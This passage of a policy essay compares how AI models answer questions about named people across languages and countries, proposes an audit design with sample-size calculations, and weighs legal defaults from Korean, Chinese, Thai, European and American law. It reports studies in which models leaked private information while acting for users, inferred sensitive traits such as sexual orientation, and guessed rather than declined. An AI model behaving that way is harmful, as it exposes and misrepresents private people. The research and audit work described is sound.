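A model can also answer without naming anyone. Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Gets Named*, asked four models with web search to recommend estate agents, car salespeople and insurance brokers in Poland, Ireland, the Netherlands and the Baltic states. Żatuchin works for Rankfor.AI, a company with a commercial interest in the subject. The 120 prompts produced 2,400 answers, of which 25.8 percent named an individual. The rate ranged from 9.3 percent for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 38.0 percent for Grok 4.5. On nine questions asked in both English and the local language, models named someone in 36.7 percent of the English answers and 15.6 percent of the local-language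 answers. With so few questions, that gap could be chance (p = 0.074).

### Invented facts

How often a model invents something depends partly on whether it guesses when it lacks an answer. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) tests this with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The firm calculates how often a model guessed instead of declining to answer, among the questions it didn't answer correctly. These rates can change quickly. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. The lowest rate it listed at about that time was 1 percent, for a small model called MiniCPM5-1B. A model with little knowledge can still have a low rate if it seldom attempts an answer.

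The test is not specifically about people, and its rate is the share of wrong guesses among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not among all questions. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on 20 of the other 40 has a rate of 50%. Still, a tendency to guess probably matters more for private people than for most subjects, because the training data contain little or nothing about nearly all private people.

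Noels and colleagues found that 8.8 percent of answers did not match the person asked about. One model described a political figure named Dmitry Pavlov as a boxer born in 1992. But they checked only whether each answer was "vaguely" about the right person. If a model had invented a prison term in an otherwise accurate account of Hood, the answer would probably have passed.

In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) tested eight models on 50 attributes, such as birthplace and eye color, of 100 famous people and 100 invented ones. The larger models were mostly right about famous people's dates of birth. On medical conditions, often fewer than one in five suggestions were correct, even when a model's guesses were fairly consistent. A model that guesses at a politician's illness is therefore likely to be wrong, and asking it again won't reliably expose the error.

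They then showed 303 residents of the European Union what GPT-4o produced about them. Participants judged 45 percent of its top guesses correct. The rate was 94 percent for sex or gender and about 83 percent for sexual orientation, but 4 percent for date of birth. GPT-4o got no one's medical condition or phone number right, though few people asked for these.

GPT-4o probably inferred much of this. When eight participants asked how many people they had killed, it answered correctly for seven, presumably because the number was zero. It did much better when people thought their name revealed their background (50 percent correct) than when they did not (28 percent). But it also did better on facts that participants had seen or put online (61 percent against 32 percent), so it may have learned some of them in training. Staufer and Morehouse leave open whether the model inferred or learned the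 facts. The difference may hardly matter to the person discussed, since the GDPR also protects sensitive facts that are inferred.

The method made guessing easier than it would be in a normal conversation. The program prompted GPT-4o to complete sentences about the person and included the first two letters of the true answer among random pairs of letters. It also instructed the model to output only the completed words. The 45 percent therefore measures what a determined tester can get out of GPT-4o, which is more than a stranger would normally get. Participants judged only 4 percent of the outputs to be privacy violations, yet 72 percent wanted models to erase or correct personal data about them.

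### Judgments

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) studied how favorably models describe people. They asked 19 models about 3,991 politically relevant figures in the same six languages. In a new conversation, they showed each model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive.

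How favorably models described people depended on both the language they answered in and the region they came from. In English, French and Spanish, models were relatively favorable to people associated with human rights, equality and the environment. In Russian, they were more critical of people who favored the West. By region, models from Arab countries stood out most. Language and region together had an even stronger effect. As an example, Buyl and colleagues compared American models answering in English with Chinese models answering in Chinese. The American models were more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were more favorable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

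The two-step method is closer to ordinary use than a political questionnaire is, because the user asks about a person. But each model graded its own text, so a difference in scores may come from the grading as well as the description. For example, a Chinese model and an American one might write the same neutral paragraph about an activist, and the Chinese model might rate it lower.

Researchers can also mistake refusals for neutral judgments. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) asked models about Catalan independence, and they often declined to take a side. If a researcher scores every refusal as neutral, a model that rarely answers looks balanced even if all its answers lean one way. Pressing a model can also change how often it takes a position. Grok took one on 9 percent of the initial questions, but on 50 percent after the user had pressed it twice.

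### Whether a disclosure fits its context

Other researchers test whether models can tell appropriate disclosures from inappropriate ones. Most rely on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy depends on whether a flow of information follows the norms of its setting. Five things define a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information, and the terms on which it is shared. A running club can send its members a list of who is coming on Tuesday. If a model gives the same list to a stranger, the recipient and the terms have changed. The theory also explains what went wrong for Oliver Sipple when the news reached his parents.

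Models can recognize privacy norms and still break them. *IDP-Bench* (2026) describes an earlier test in which models behaved differently when carrying out tasks than when answering direct questions about privacy. Leading models leaked private information in more than 25 percent of interactions when acting for users. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) says that small variations in a case can change a model's judgment. Some cases in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) involve a person who is allowed to receive the information in one role but asks for it in another, as a doctor might at a school meeting.

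These tests often use prepared emails, dialogues or office tasks, so they provide little evidence of how models respond when strangers ask about a real person. They also need a standard for the right answer, which some take from statutes, including the GDPR and HIPAA, the American law on medical records, according to *MPCI-Bench* (2026). A model could do well by one country's norms and badly by another's, and tests of this kind can't establish which norms it should follow.

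Written rules also leave gaps. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on more than 300,000 scenarios that each forced a choice between values. Violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios where the models disagreed strongly. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that even models trained on the same specification diverged. The scenarios covered values in general, but OpenAI's rules on a politician's illness have a similar gap, so its models may well answer such questions inconsistently.

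### What the studies varied

| Study | Behavior measured | User's location | Language of the question | Nationality of the person discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noels and colleagues | Refusing, omitting | Not varied | Six languages | Varied, by place of birth |
| Buyl and colleagues | Judging | Not varied | Six languages | Many countries, but compared mainly by political views |
| Staufer and Morehouse | Guessing personal facts | Not varied | Not varied | Participants from 19 EU countries, not compared |
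| Żatuchin | Naming or leaving out a person | Not varied | Five languages | Four European markets |
| Dupré | Refusing to give an address | Not varied | Not varied | Not varied |

The user's location is the least tested of the three. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) comes fairly close. It compared American, British and Australian political contexts while keeping the language English, but it asked about issues rather than people. Żatuchin also mentions an audit by Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues that gave 43 models personas in different locations and asked them to name experts. Neither study shows whether users in Paris and Chicago get the same answer about a neighbor's conviction.

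### Why a skew does not show a choice

Training data, language and filters can all lead a model to refuse more questions about Chinese politicians than about French ones, so such a difference does not by itself show that the company wanted it.

A model can pick up another country's censorship from its training data. Noels and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ahmed and Knockel, who found that Western models avoided topics banned in China when prompted in Simplified Chinese, which is used on the mainland, but not in Traditional Chinese, which is used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The models more likely learned this from text shaped by Chinese censors than from a deliberate choice by an American company. Such text could also help explain why Claude and GPT-4o refused more often in Chinese.

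A model may also work less well in some languages. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put political questions to models in Switzerland's national languages. Language hardly affected the positions of GPT-5.4 or Claude, but it changed those of Mistral's model and Llama. Mistral's diverged most in Romansh, which has about 60,000 regular speakers. The shifts did not match the political differences between Swiss language regions.

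A company builds its own filters, but they may have effects it didn't intend. A filter for violent content might block a general's biography because it mentions a massacre. Noels and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of filters by separating error messages and prewritten replies from refusals the model generated. DeepSeek and Gemini returned error messages, and Gemini did so far more often with its default filters on. But the two sets of Gemini answers came from different versions of the model, so the filters may not account for the whole difference.

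Intent is hard to infer from refusals. In an older case, Claude 3 Haiku refused to predict exit poll results for Kamala Harris but not for Donald Trump. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) conjectures that such refusals came from deliberate safeguards against misleading election forecasts. That may be right, but such a safeguard should have covered both candidates. The difference looks more like a rule that worked unevenly than a decision to protect Harris.

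A company most plausibly chose its model's response deliberately when the model gives the same prewritten reply about many people, because somebody wrote that reply. GigaChat and YandexGPT both gave such replies. Even then, the company may have been obeying a law or avoiding trouble with a government rather than acting on its own views.

### An audit that would settle more

A better audit would ask each model the five test questions while varying the auditor's location, the language and the home country of the person asked about, one at a time. Auditors could work in Germany, France and the United States and ask in German, French and English about people from all three countries, which makes 27 combinations for each question. To vary only the location, they would send the same English question about the same person from a local account in each country. They would do this once with web search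 and once without, since search results also differ by country.

Nationality is harder to isolate because a German politician and an American one differ in many other ways. Auditors would have to match them by office, years in politics, amount of press coverage and seriousness of any scandal. When testing how models handle old convictions and compiled profiles, auditors should not collect sensitive facts about strangers. They could recruit volunteers and also invent people, giving the model fictional news reports and club pages about the invented ones. They could then change an invented person's nationality and keep every other detail the same.

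Testing models with invented people would also help auditors separate the causes of a skew. No training text describes invented people, so if the skew appears only with real people, the likely cause is the training data about them. If it appears with both, auditors could compare the company's app with its programming interface, which may lack the app's filters and instructions. If a developer publishes a model's weights from before and after it was trained to follow instructions, auditors could compare the two versions to see whether that training introduced the skew, though this would not show that anyone intended it.

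Auditors should mark each answer separately for refusing, omitting, inventing and judging. They should list the relevant facts in advance instead of relying on what most models mention, and check that the source for any accusation contains it. Raters from all three countries could judge the tone without knowing where the question came from. People should also check the refusals by hand. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), an automatic filter flagged 67 answers as refusals in one set of prompts about nationalities, and a hand check confirmed 63. All four errors concerned North Koreans, and every confirmed refusal came from one model, Llama 3.1, so an average across models would have been misleading.

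The audit also has to be large. Suppose a model refuses 10 percent of questions about Germans and 15 percent about Americans. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the 5 percent significance level, auditors need about 680 independent questions in each condition:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 680

Models probably invent crimes much less often than they refuse to answer, and distinguishing a rate of 1 percent from 2 percent takes about 2,300 questions per condition. Auditors comparing languages or locations can often use fewer, because they can ask about the same people in both conditions.

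Repeated answers to the same question add less information than independent answers because they resemble one another. Żatuchin had 20 answers to each prompt, with a correlation of 0.258 between them. This reduced the effective sample size by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.258, or 5.9, so the 2,400 answers carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. With the same correlation, auditors who asked about 276 people five times each, for about 1,380 answers, would get as much information as if they had asked about 680 people once each.

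Asking 680 questions in each of the 27 combinations for each of the five test questions would require 91,800 answers per model. Noels and colleagues analyzed more answers in total, but across 14 models and with one simple prompt. Finding the matched people and checking the answers by hand would take the most time.

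## One default for the whole world

A company could decide that its model should treat all countries alike. OpenAI comes close to this in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), which applies the Model Spec wherever the company's models are used. In ChatGPT, localization may change an answer's language or tone, but not the substance or balance of its facts.

The argument for a single default runs as follows:

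1. People deserve equal treatment wherever they live.
2. Text crosses borders at once, so a rule for one country protects nobody for long.
3. One rule is predictable, and outsiders can audit it.
4. Therefore a model should have one default for the whole world.

The case for equal treatment is strongest where the danger is the same everywhere. A stalker who learns a woman's running route can wait for her in Lyon or in Denver. The case is weaker where the harm depends on what people consider private. Stating a person's taxable income intrudes less on a Finn than on a French person, so a single rule that allowed models to do it would upset only the French person.

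Text can cross borders, but most of a model's answers stay in one country. Anyone in the world could read Grok's false post about Campact, while an answer in a private chat usually has one reader and affects another country only if that reader passes it on or the person discussed lives there. The fact that text can cross borders therefore supports a single worldwide rule much better for public posts than for private chats, even if some courts, like the one in Munich, decline to limit their orders to one country.

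A single rule would also simplify an audit, because any unexplained difference between Berlin and Boston would be a mistake. But predictability depends more on precision than on uniformity. Mor, Abend and colleagues point out in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that rules usually give more certainty than broad standards, which leave more room for biased decisions. A worldwide instruction to weigh privacy against access to information would be less predictable than two precise rules, one for Germany and one for the United States. A mistake in a worldwide rule also affects people in every country. OpenAI blocked Brian Hood's name after a complaint in Australia, but the block hid his record from Americans too.

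Even if every premise held, the argument would not settle which default to choose. A model that refused all questions about named people, for example, would treat everyone equally and be very easy to audit. At least four other defaults are more serious candidates: the strictest rule found anywhere, the law of the company's home country, international human rights law, and only the rules that the legal traditions share.

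### The strictest rule found anywhere

A company that never wants to break a law could apply the strictest one everywhere. To find it, the company would soon have to look beyond Europe and the United States.

In South Korea, anyone who publicly states a true fact that damages another person's reputation risks up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 5 million won under Article 307(1) of the Criminal Act. Article 310 exempts true statements made "solely" in the public interest, though judges read "solely" as "mainly". According to *Criminal Defamation via Truthful Statements Under Korean Law* (2026), telling one person can count as public if that person might spread the story. In the United States, a claim over private facts normally fails if only one person was told, so a chatbot's answer to a single user carries more legal risk in South Korea.

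Korean decisions about criminal records depend heavily on the speaker's purpose. One court accepted that members of a cooperative should know about their head's convictions. Another refused the exemption because the speaker mainly wanted to disparage the person. A model seldom has enough information to identify its user's purpose. The law also leaves some uncertainty for journalists. In June 2026, the Constitutional Court's full bench took up a complaint by two reporters from the broadcaster KBS, whom the courts had held liable for reports that included a businessman's criminal record (김, 2026, *헌재, '한주희 회장 명예훼손' KBS 기자 재판소원 전원재판부 회부*).

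The Constitutional Court upheld Article 307(1) in February 2021 by five votes to four. The Asia Business Daily's *Implications of the Constitutional Ruling on 'Defamation by Fact Statement'* explains that the majority cited the need to protect matters such as medical history, sexual orientation and family affairs, while the dissenters thought it would be enough to punish only disclosures of that kind. Legislators have proposed repeal several times since. The latest such bill recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Network Act including provisions on decriminalisation of true-fact defamation* (2026) dates from June 30, 2026, and is still under deliberation.

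South Korea also defines public figures in its own way. A law on online falsehoods that took effect in July 2026 lists election candidates, party leaders, certain senior officials, media executives and people who control major conglomerates. Jung (2026) reports in *Korea's 'fake news' law is in force* that the list leaves out celebrities. A film star whom American judges would treat as a public figure for every purpose is therefore a private person under the Korean law.

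China's Civil Code, in force since January 2021, devotes a book to personality rights, including rights to one's name, likeness, reputation and privacy. Much of it resembles German law. Article 1025 protects reporting in the public interest unless the reporter invents or distorts facts, fails to check them reasonably, or uses insulting language. Article 1028 lets people demand that the media correct or delete inaccurate reports. But Chinese law also protects the honor of official "heroes and martyrs". In 2021 a court in Nanjing sent the blogger Qiu Ziming to prison for eight months for questioning the official account of soldiers' deaths in a border clash with India.

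Thailand's lèse-majesté law, Article 112 of the Criminal Code, prescribes three to fifteen years in prison for defaming, insulting or threatening the king, queen, heir or regent. Anyone can file a complaint. *The unsayable* (2026), a report by the international human rights federation FIDH, counts 461 people charged between May 2014 and July 2026. On November 23, 2026, an appeals court upheld the conviction of Rukchanok Srinork, an opposition member of parliament, over one social media post (Saksornchai, 2026, *Thai court upholds royal defamation conviction for opposition lawmaker*). The court dropped the charges over a second post, cut her sentence from six years to three and released her on bail. She plans to appeal. An amnesty for political cases took effect in August, but its third section excludes Article 112 cases (Thai Lawyers for Human Rights, 2026).

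A model that followed all these laws by default would refuse to write the insulting poem or compile the profile, and would leave out the old conviction. It would say little about a leader's illness beyond official announcements. It would avoid inventing crimes but might also omit real ones. Since the law rarely requires a model to answer, the safest way to follow the strictest rule is to say nothing. This would hurt voters and tenants, as well as people like Hood, whose record does them credit. A student in Canada would not get a frank answer about the Thai king, though it is doubtful that a company should obey Article 112 even inside Thailand.

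### The Brussels effect

Companies sometimes adopt one jurisdiction's strict rules everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the Brussels effect when the rules come from the European Union. Bradford argues that it happens without a treaty if several conditions hold. The market must be too valuable to leave, and the regulator must be able and willing to enforce strict rules. Companies must be unable to escape the rules by moving, which is why consumer protection rules spread more easily than taxes on capital. Following the strict rule everywhere must also be cheaper or easier than running separate versions.

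Companies differed on whether to extend the GDPR's protections worldwide. In 2018 Microsoft extended the regulation's main rights to its consumer customers everywhere. Facebook moved the contracts of about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish subsidiary to its American parent company, so the GDPR would not cover them.

AI models fit the theory only in part. Users everywhere share the same weights, so a European rule about training data may change answers in Chicago too. But companies can easily vary system instructions and filters, so a European rule about answers may not have that effect. The EU is also less eager than it was to set rules for the world. *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?*, from the American think tank CEPA, describes a "Washington Pull" toward more permissive rules, and Verfassungsblog's *European AI FOMO* (2026) describes the European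 Commission as moving away from its global ambition. A woman in Nairobi who is protected only because Europe is a large market can lose that protection through a vote in which she has no part.

### The law of the company's home country

The opposite complaint is that American companies export American ideas about speech. In *The New Governors* (2018), the legal scholar Kate Klonick traced the early rules of Facebook, YouTube and Twitter to American lawyers who had absorbed First Amendment norms. The companies' rules could also be restrictive. In 2016 Facebook removed a famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, including from the page of Norway's prime minister, for breaking its rules on nudity. It restored the photograph after protests.

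A company has some reason to follow its home law openly, since its lawyers know that law best and its home courts can enforce it. But this is hard to reconcile with equal treatment. OpenAI is American, Mistral French and DeepSeek Chinese, so a woman in Lisbon would have different protection depending on which app her neighbor used to ask about her.

American law is also an odd source for a default, because it usually leaves a company free either to answer or to refuse. If a company's default were to provide everything American law permits, users would get the most information, but people outside the United States would lose the most. They cannot vote for the legislators who might change that law, and a private person with an old conviction could expect little help from an American court.

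### International human rights law

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966, has more than 170 parties and protects privacy, reputation and speech. Article 17 prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy and unlawful attacks on honor and reputation. Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". A state may restrict that freedom only by law, and only where necessary for a listed purpose, such as respect for the rights or reputations of others.

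Mor and colleagues argue that human rights law would have given Anthropic's constitution an internationally legitimate foundation and a common language across countries. They note that the January 2026 text never mentions "human rights", although its predecessor referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This is a fair criticism of a company whose model is used in so many countries, but adding the words would not settle much. OpenAI calls human rights "paramount" to its mission, but that commitment doesn't determine whether a model should mention someone's drunk-driving conviction.

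The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights binds states. Companies have only a non-binding responsibility to respect human rights, under principles that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. A company can still apply the test in Article 19 by publishing its restrictions and limiting them to what is necessary. The harder problem is that the treaty is vague about conflicts between reputation and speech, since it ranks neither above the other.

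The Covenant is less vague about extreme cases. In its 2011 general comment on Article 19, the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, said that states should never imprison people for defamation, that insulting a public figure is not enough to justify a penalty, and that penalties should not be heavier merely because of who the target is. Thailand's Article 112 clearly fails these standards. Germany's section 188, with its higher penalties for insulting politicians, looks doubtful. The Committee told South Korea in 2015 to stop treating true statements as criminal defamation, according to Open Net Korea's *Open Net Welcomes the Proposal of Bills to Abolish Criminal Defamation* (2025), and in 2023 it asked the country to consider decriminalizing defamation altogether.

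The Committee is closer to Europe on personal data. In 1988 it read Article 17 as requiring states to regulate how private bodies collect and store personal information on computers, and as giving people a right to have errors in files about them corrected.

Under a default built on these readings, a model would correct the false accusation, discuss an illness that affects a politician's work, write the poem, and refuse to compile the full profile. OpenAI wrote something fairly close to this for its own reasons. The readings don't settle the case of the old conviction. The European Court of Human Rights applied a treaty with similar articles when it let Belgium remove a doctor's name from an archive, but nothing in the Covenant clearly shows that the California judges in *Gates* were wrong. The obvious losers would be monarchs and ministers who now have special protection. People with old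 convictions may lose too, because the company would have to guess what the Covenant requires for them.

### Only what the traditions share

A company could instead keep to the common ground between legal traditions. It could let the model say only what every tradition permits, but that is the strictest rule again. Or it could block only what every tradition forbids. The model would then be about as permissive as American law, which usually forbids less than the others.

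The permissive version would still set some minimum limits. Korean, Chinese, German and American law all decline to protect a knowingly false accusation, so the company could require a source for any crime its model attributes to someone. The limits would also stop the model from helping a user who has made clear that they want to find and hurt someone. They would give no reason to withhold the conviction, the illness or most of the poem, so they would not satisfy people who object mainly to true statements.

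The table compares the four candidates, with the United States as the home country and "shared ground" in the permissive sense.

| Request | Strictest rule | Home-country law | Human rights law | Shared ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false accusation | Avoid accusations, even true ones | Correct it once the company knows | Correct it, with some tolerance for honest errors about public figures | Require a source and correct errors on good evidence |
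| An old conviction | Leave it out | May report it | No clear answer | May report it |
| A politician's illness | Official announcements only | May report true information | Report what bears on the office | May report true information |
| An insulting poem | Refuse | May write it | Write it, without inciting hatred | May write it |
| A compiled profile | Refuse | May usually compile it | Limit it to what a legitimate purpose needs | Compile it unless the user shows an intent to harm |

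### What people in different countries want

Public opinion doesn't follow the legal traditions neatly. In 2015 the Pew Research Center asked people in 38 countries whether the government should be able to stop statements that offend minority groups. In Germany 70 percent said yes, in France 48 percent and in the United States 28 percent, so the French were about as far from the Germans as from the Americans. The survey is old, and it asked about government bans on statements that offend groups, so it is only indirect evidence of how people view a model's jokes about one politician.

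A newer survey of 33 countries by the Future of Free Speech, a research center at Vanderbilt University, ranked Norway and Denmark highest in support for free speech. The United States fell from third place in 2021 to ninth in 2024. A company that assumed Europeans want caution and Americans want frankness would misjudge many of its users.

Opinions on privacy seem to differ less between countries. In a 2019 survey of 25 economies for the Canadian think tank CIGI, 78 percent of internet users said they were concerned about their online privacy. In a Pew survey published in 2020, 74 percent of Americans said it was more important to keep things about themselves from being searchable than to be able to discover useful information about others. But people answering such questions think mainly of their own privacy, and those who want their own past hidden may still want to know about their landlord's.

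AI companies have also consulted the public, but they have learned little about how views differ between countries. CIP's *AI Risk Prioritization* describes a June 2023 consultation on AI risks in which OpenAI took part, but all 1,000 participants were American. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, though roughly a third of the participants lived in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible answers to sensitive prompts. OpenAI compared these rankings with those of a model applying the Model Spec, and the two agreed about 80 percent of the time.

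Participants disagreed mostly about the limits of speech, such as political, sexual and graphic content. OpenAI acknowledged "cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone", but it did not report results by country. All participants had to read English, so the national samples were probably more alike than the populations they came from. Agreement could also average 80 percent even if most participants in one country disagreed. The exercise therefore supports a single default for matters such as expressing uncertainty, on which agreement was high, but it offers little help with the poem.

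### A thousand questions about old convictions

Better surveys might show how often people want an answer, but not how much a harm should count. Suppose, with invented figures, that users ask a model 1,000 questions about old convictions. In 900 cases the user has a legitimate reason and the answer is useful. In the other 100 the answer does harm, for instance by costing a man his job over something he did at nineteen. Let *w* be the number of useful answers that one such harm outweighs. Refusing every question prevents 100 harms and sacrifices 900 useful answers, so it is better than answering them all only if

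100 × *w* > 900, or *w* > 9.

The German judges who stopped the film about the Lebach murders might well set *w* above nine, while the California judges in *Gates* would probably set it much lower.

A more selective policy can narrow the disagreement. Suppose the model leaves the conviction out of general answers but discusses it when a user asks about the crime or explains why they need to know. If this prevents 60 of the harms and loses 120 useful answers, it is better than answering everything when *w* is above 2, and better than refusing everything when *w* is below 19.5. Someone who puts *w* at 5 and someone who puts it at 15 would disagree about a total refusal, but both would choose this policy.

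Someone who sets *w* at 1 would still want every question answered, and someone who sets it at 30 would want them all refused. More data about users could change the 900 and the 100, but not *w*. Some people would reject the calculation itself. An American might say that nobody should have to prove that a true statement is useful, and a German might say that human dignity is inviolable, so no amount of benefit to landlords can outweigh it.

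## Different behavior by country

The main argument for varying a model's behavior by country is that voters have a better claim to set the rules than the unelected staff of a company such as OpenAI. People reasonably disagree about how much a reputation is worth, and no company can calculate how many useful answers should outweigh one ruined reputation, but a country can settle the matter for itself by making a law. Germans elect the parliament that may soon narrow section 188, and Californians elected the legislators who passed the Delete Act.

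Laws don't always reflect what the public wants. In June 2026 almost every German party wanted to abolish section 188, while most Germans polled wanted to keep it. Judges created the actual malice rule and blocked the Lebach film, and voters can't overturn a constitutional court's ruling at the next election. Still, people can campaign for a new law or a constitutional amendment, but they have no comparable way to change a model specification.

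The argument for varying behavior by country also settles only part of a company's default. American law leaves a company free to answer or refuse questions about an old conviction, so the company still has to decide whether its model should mention one to users in the United States. In practice, varying behavior by country means keeping one common default and adding restrictions where local law requires them.

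Questions that involve two countries are harder. If a man in Texas asks about a woman in Munich, Texans and Germans may both feel that the answer concerns them.

### Which country counts

Lawyers use the term "connecting factor" for the fact that decides which country's law applies. For an AI model's answer about a person, the main candidates are where the user is, where the person discussed lives, and where the company has its seat.

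The user's location is the easiest test to apply, because a company can usually estimate it from the IP address. It also fits the argument from democratic authority fairly well, because each public then decides what its own members may find out. But it makes the protection of the person being discussed depend on the laws of countries where they have never lived or voted.

The law of the place where the person discussed lives fits the harm better, since that is where people mostly lose jobs and friends. But a model often has only a name, which several people may share. To find the right law, it would first have to find out where the person lives, a detail that privacy rules are meant to protect.

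Applying the law of the country where the AI company is based makes that law the worldwide default. The public where the user lives, or where the person being discussed lives, has a say only if that is also the company's home country.

The employers, landlords and neighbors who ask about a private person usually live in the same country as that person, so the law where the user is and the law where the person lives are usually the same. Choosing between them matters more for emigrants, people who work across a border, and anyone known abroad.

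### The center of interests

European courts have faced much the same problem with websites. In the leading judgment, *eDate Advertising and MGN* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided two cases together. In the first, a German court had sentenced a man to life in prison in 1993 for murdering a well-known actor. An Austrian website kept a 1999 report on his appeal, with his full name, available until June 2007, and he asked the German courts to stop the website from naming him again in connection with the crime. In the second, the French actor Olivier Martinez and his father sued in Paris over a British newspaper's online story about Martinez and the singer Kylie Minogue.

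Under the older rule for printed newspapers, a claimant could seek full damages where the publisher was based, or sue in each country where the paper circulated for the damage done there. The CJEU thought that counting copies made little sense online, because people can read a web page anywhere and the damage in each country is often impossible to measure. It therefore also let claimants sue for all the damage within the EU in the country where they have their center of interests, which is usually where they live but may be where they work.

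The judges considered this fair to publishers, who can know the centers of interests of the people they write about. That argument is good for newspapers but weaker for chatbots, because an editor chooses the subject of a story, while nobody at OpenAI knows in advance which names users will type.

*eDate* is mainly about which court may hear a case, but the CJEU also limited how strict the applicable law can be. With certain exceptions, an EU country may not hold an online service to stricter requirements than those of the EU country where the service is based. An AI company with a subsidiary in Dublin could therefore argue that a German court may demand no more of it than Irish law does. A company based only in the United States cannot rely on this limit.

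A claimant's home law is not always more favorable, either. When Germany's Federal Court of Justice referred the convicted man's case to the CJEU, it indicated that he would lose under German law.

The judges of LG München I had to decide which law applied before ruling on Google's AI Overviews. They had jurisdiction because both publishers were based in Munich and people there could read the overviews. They found no EU law that settled the claim. The GDPR protects only human beings, and the EU's AI Act, as far as it already applied, provided only for complaints to a regulator and left other remedies untouched. The Rome II Regulation, which determines which law applies to most claims over harm, excludes violations of personality rights.

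That left Article 40 of the Introductory Act to the German Civil Code. Its basic rule applies the law of the country where the defendant acted, which for a model's developer might be the United States. But the injured party can demand the law of the country where the harm took effect. The publishers did so, and the court applied German law because the text mainly addressed German-speaking users. Article 40 favors the person discussed, who can pick whichever of the two laws is better for them.

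### Two questions about old convictions

Suppose a user in Austin, Texas, asks a model about a bookkeeper in Munich with a twenty-year-old fraud conviction, and a user in Munich asks about a bookkeeper in Austin with the same record. Both bookkeepers are private people, and neither user says why they want to know.

| Connecting factor | User in Austin, bookkeeper in Munich | User in Munich, bookkeeper in Austin |
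|---|---|---|
| User's location | May report the conviction | Leave it out of a general answer |
| Home of the person discussed | Leave it out of a general answer | May report the conviction |
| Seat of an American company | May report the conviction | May report the conviction |
| Seat of a French company | Leave it out of a general answer | Leave it out of a general answer |

The law in force doesn't match any single row. If the user is in Austin, European data protection law probably doesn't require the company to hide the conviction, judging by how the CJEU has limited the right to be forgotten. The Munich bookkeeper could try to sue in Germany for a violation of her personality right, but she would have to show that an answer read in Texas took effect in Germany. In 2011 the Federal Court of Justice refused to hear a businessman's claim over a Russian-language web post about a reunion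 in Moscow, even though he lived in Germany and could read it there. The bookkeeper's case would be much stronger if the user sent the answer to her colleagues.

If a user in Munich asks an OpenAI model about a bookkeeper in Austin, the GDPR can protect the bookkeeper. It applies to companies with an establishment in the EU, regardless of the nationality or residence of the people whose data they handle, and OpenAI serves European users through its Irish subsidiary. The bookkeeper would therefore have European protection when a stranger in Munich asks, but hardly any protection when the question comes from neighbors in Austin, who could do far more harm.

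This follows from letting each country's people decide what they may find out, though it looks odd. A company could reasonably set its model's default by the user's location and leave the courts to consider where the person discussed lives. If that person sues, the court will know who they are and where they live.

### How far a European order reaches

A court that has found a violation must also decide where its order applies. The CJEU (2019) faced this question in a dispute between Google and the French data protection authority, CNIL. In May 2015, CNIL demanded that Google apply each removal of links to every version of its search engine worldwide. Google removed the links only from its versions for EU countries, so someone in France could still find them by switching to another version. Google later offered to block the links for anyone whose IP address placed them in the country where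 the person concerned lived, whichever version they used. CNIL rejected that offer and fined Google €100,000 in March 2016. Google argued that worldwide removal would interfere with other countries and unduly restrict freedom of information.

In its *Judgment in Case C-507/17* (2019), usually known as *Google v CNIL*, the CJEU mostly agreed with Google, ruling that a search engine does not have to remove links from all its versions worldwide. It must remove them from its versions for every EU country and discourage people inside the EU from reaching them through other versions. The court observed that many countries do not recognize a right to have links removed, and that countries balance privacy and access to information differently. France's highest administrative court annulled the CNIL's fine against Google in 2020.

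However, EU law doesn't prohibit worldwide removal either. A national court or authority may order it, as IPPT's *Google v CNIL* (2019) notes. The ruling therefore gives a company a reason to vary its model's answers by country, but doesn't guarantee that doing so will satisfy every European court.

Nine days later the CJEU ruled on a complaint by Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, who led the Austrian Greens. A Facebook user had called her a "lousy traitor" and a "corrupt oaf", and the Austrian courts had found the comments unlawful. According to the CJEU's *Judgment in Case C-18/18* (2019), EU law allows a court to order Facebook to remove identical comments and, in certain circumstances, equivalent ones. EU law also allows the order to apply worldwide, within the framework of international law. The European Audiovisual Observatory explains that the relevant directive set no territorial limit.

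Orders against equivalent content would matter a great deal for AI models because they rarely write the same sentence twice. Reed Smith's *Monitoring online content* (2019) reports that critics say the judgment could let EU countries inclined to censorship set speech standards for the whole world through their courts, and that it has been argued to contradict *Google v CNIL*.

The contradiction is smaller than it seems, since both judgments leave worldwide orders to national courts. The accusation of censorship is harder to answer, because American law would almost certainly protect someone who called a party leader a corrupt oaf, and a worldwide order would block speech that Americans have chosen to allow. A worldwide order against an invented murder accusation would be much easier to defend, because the two traditions agree about known falsehoods.

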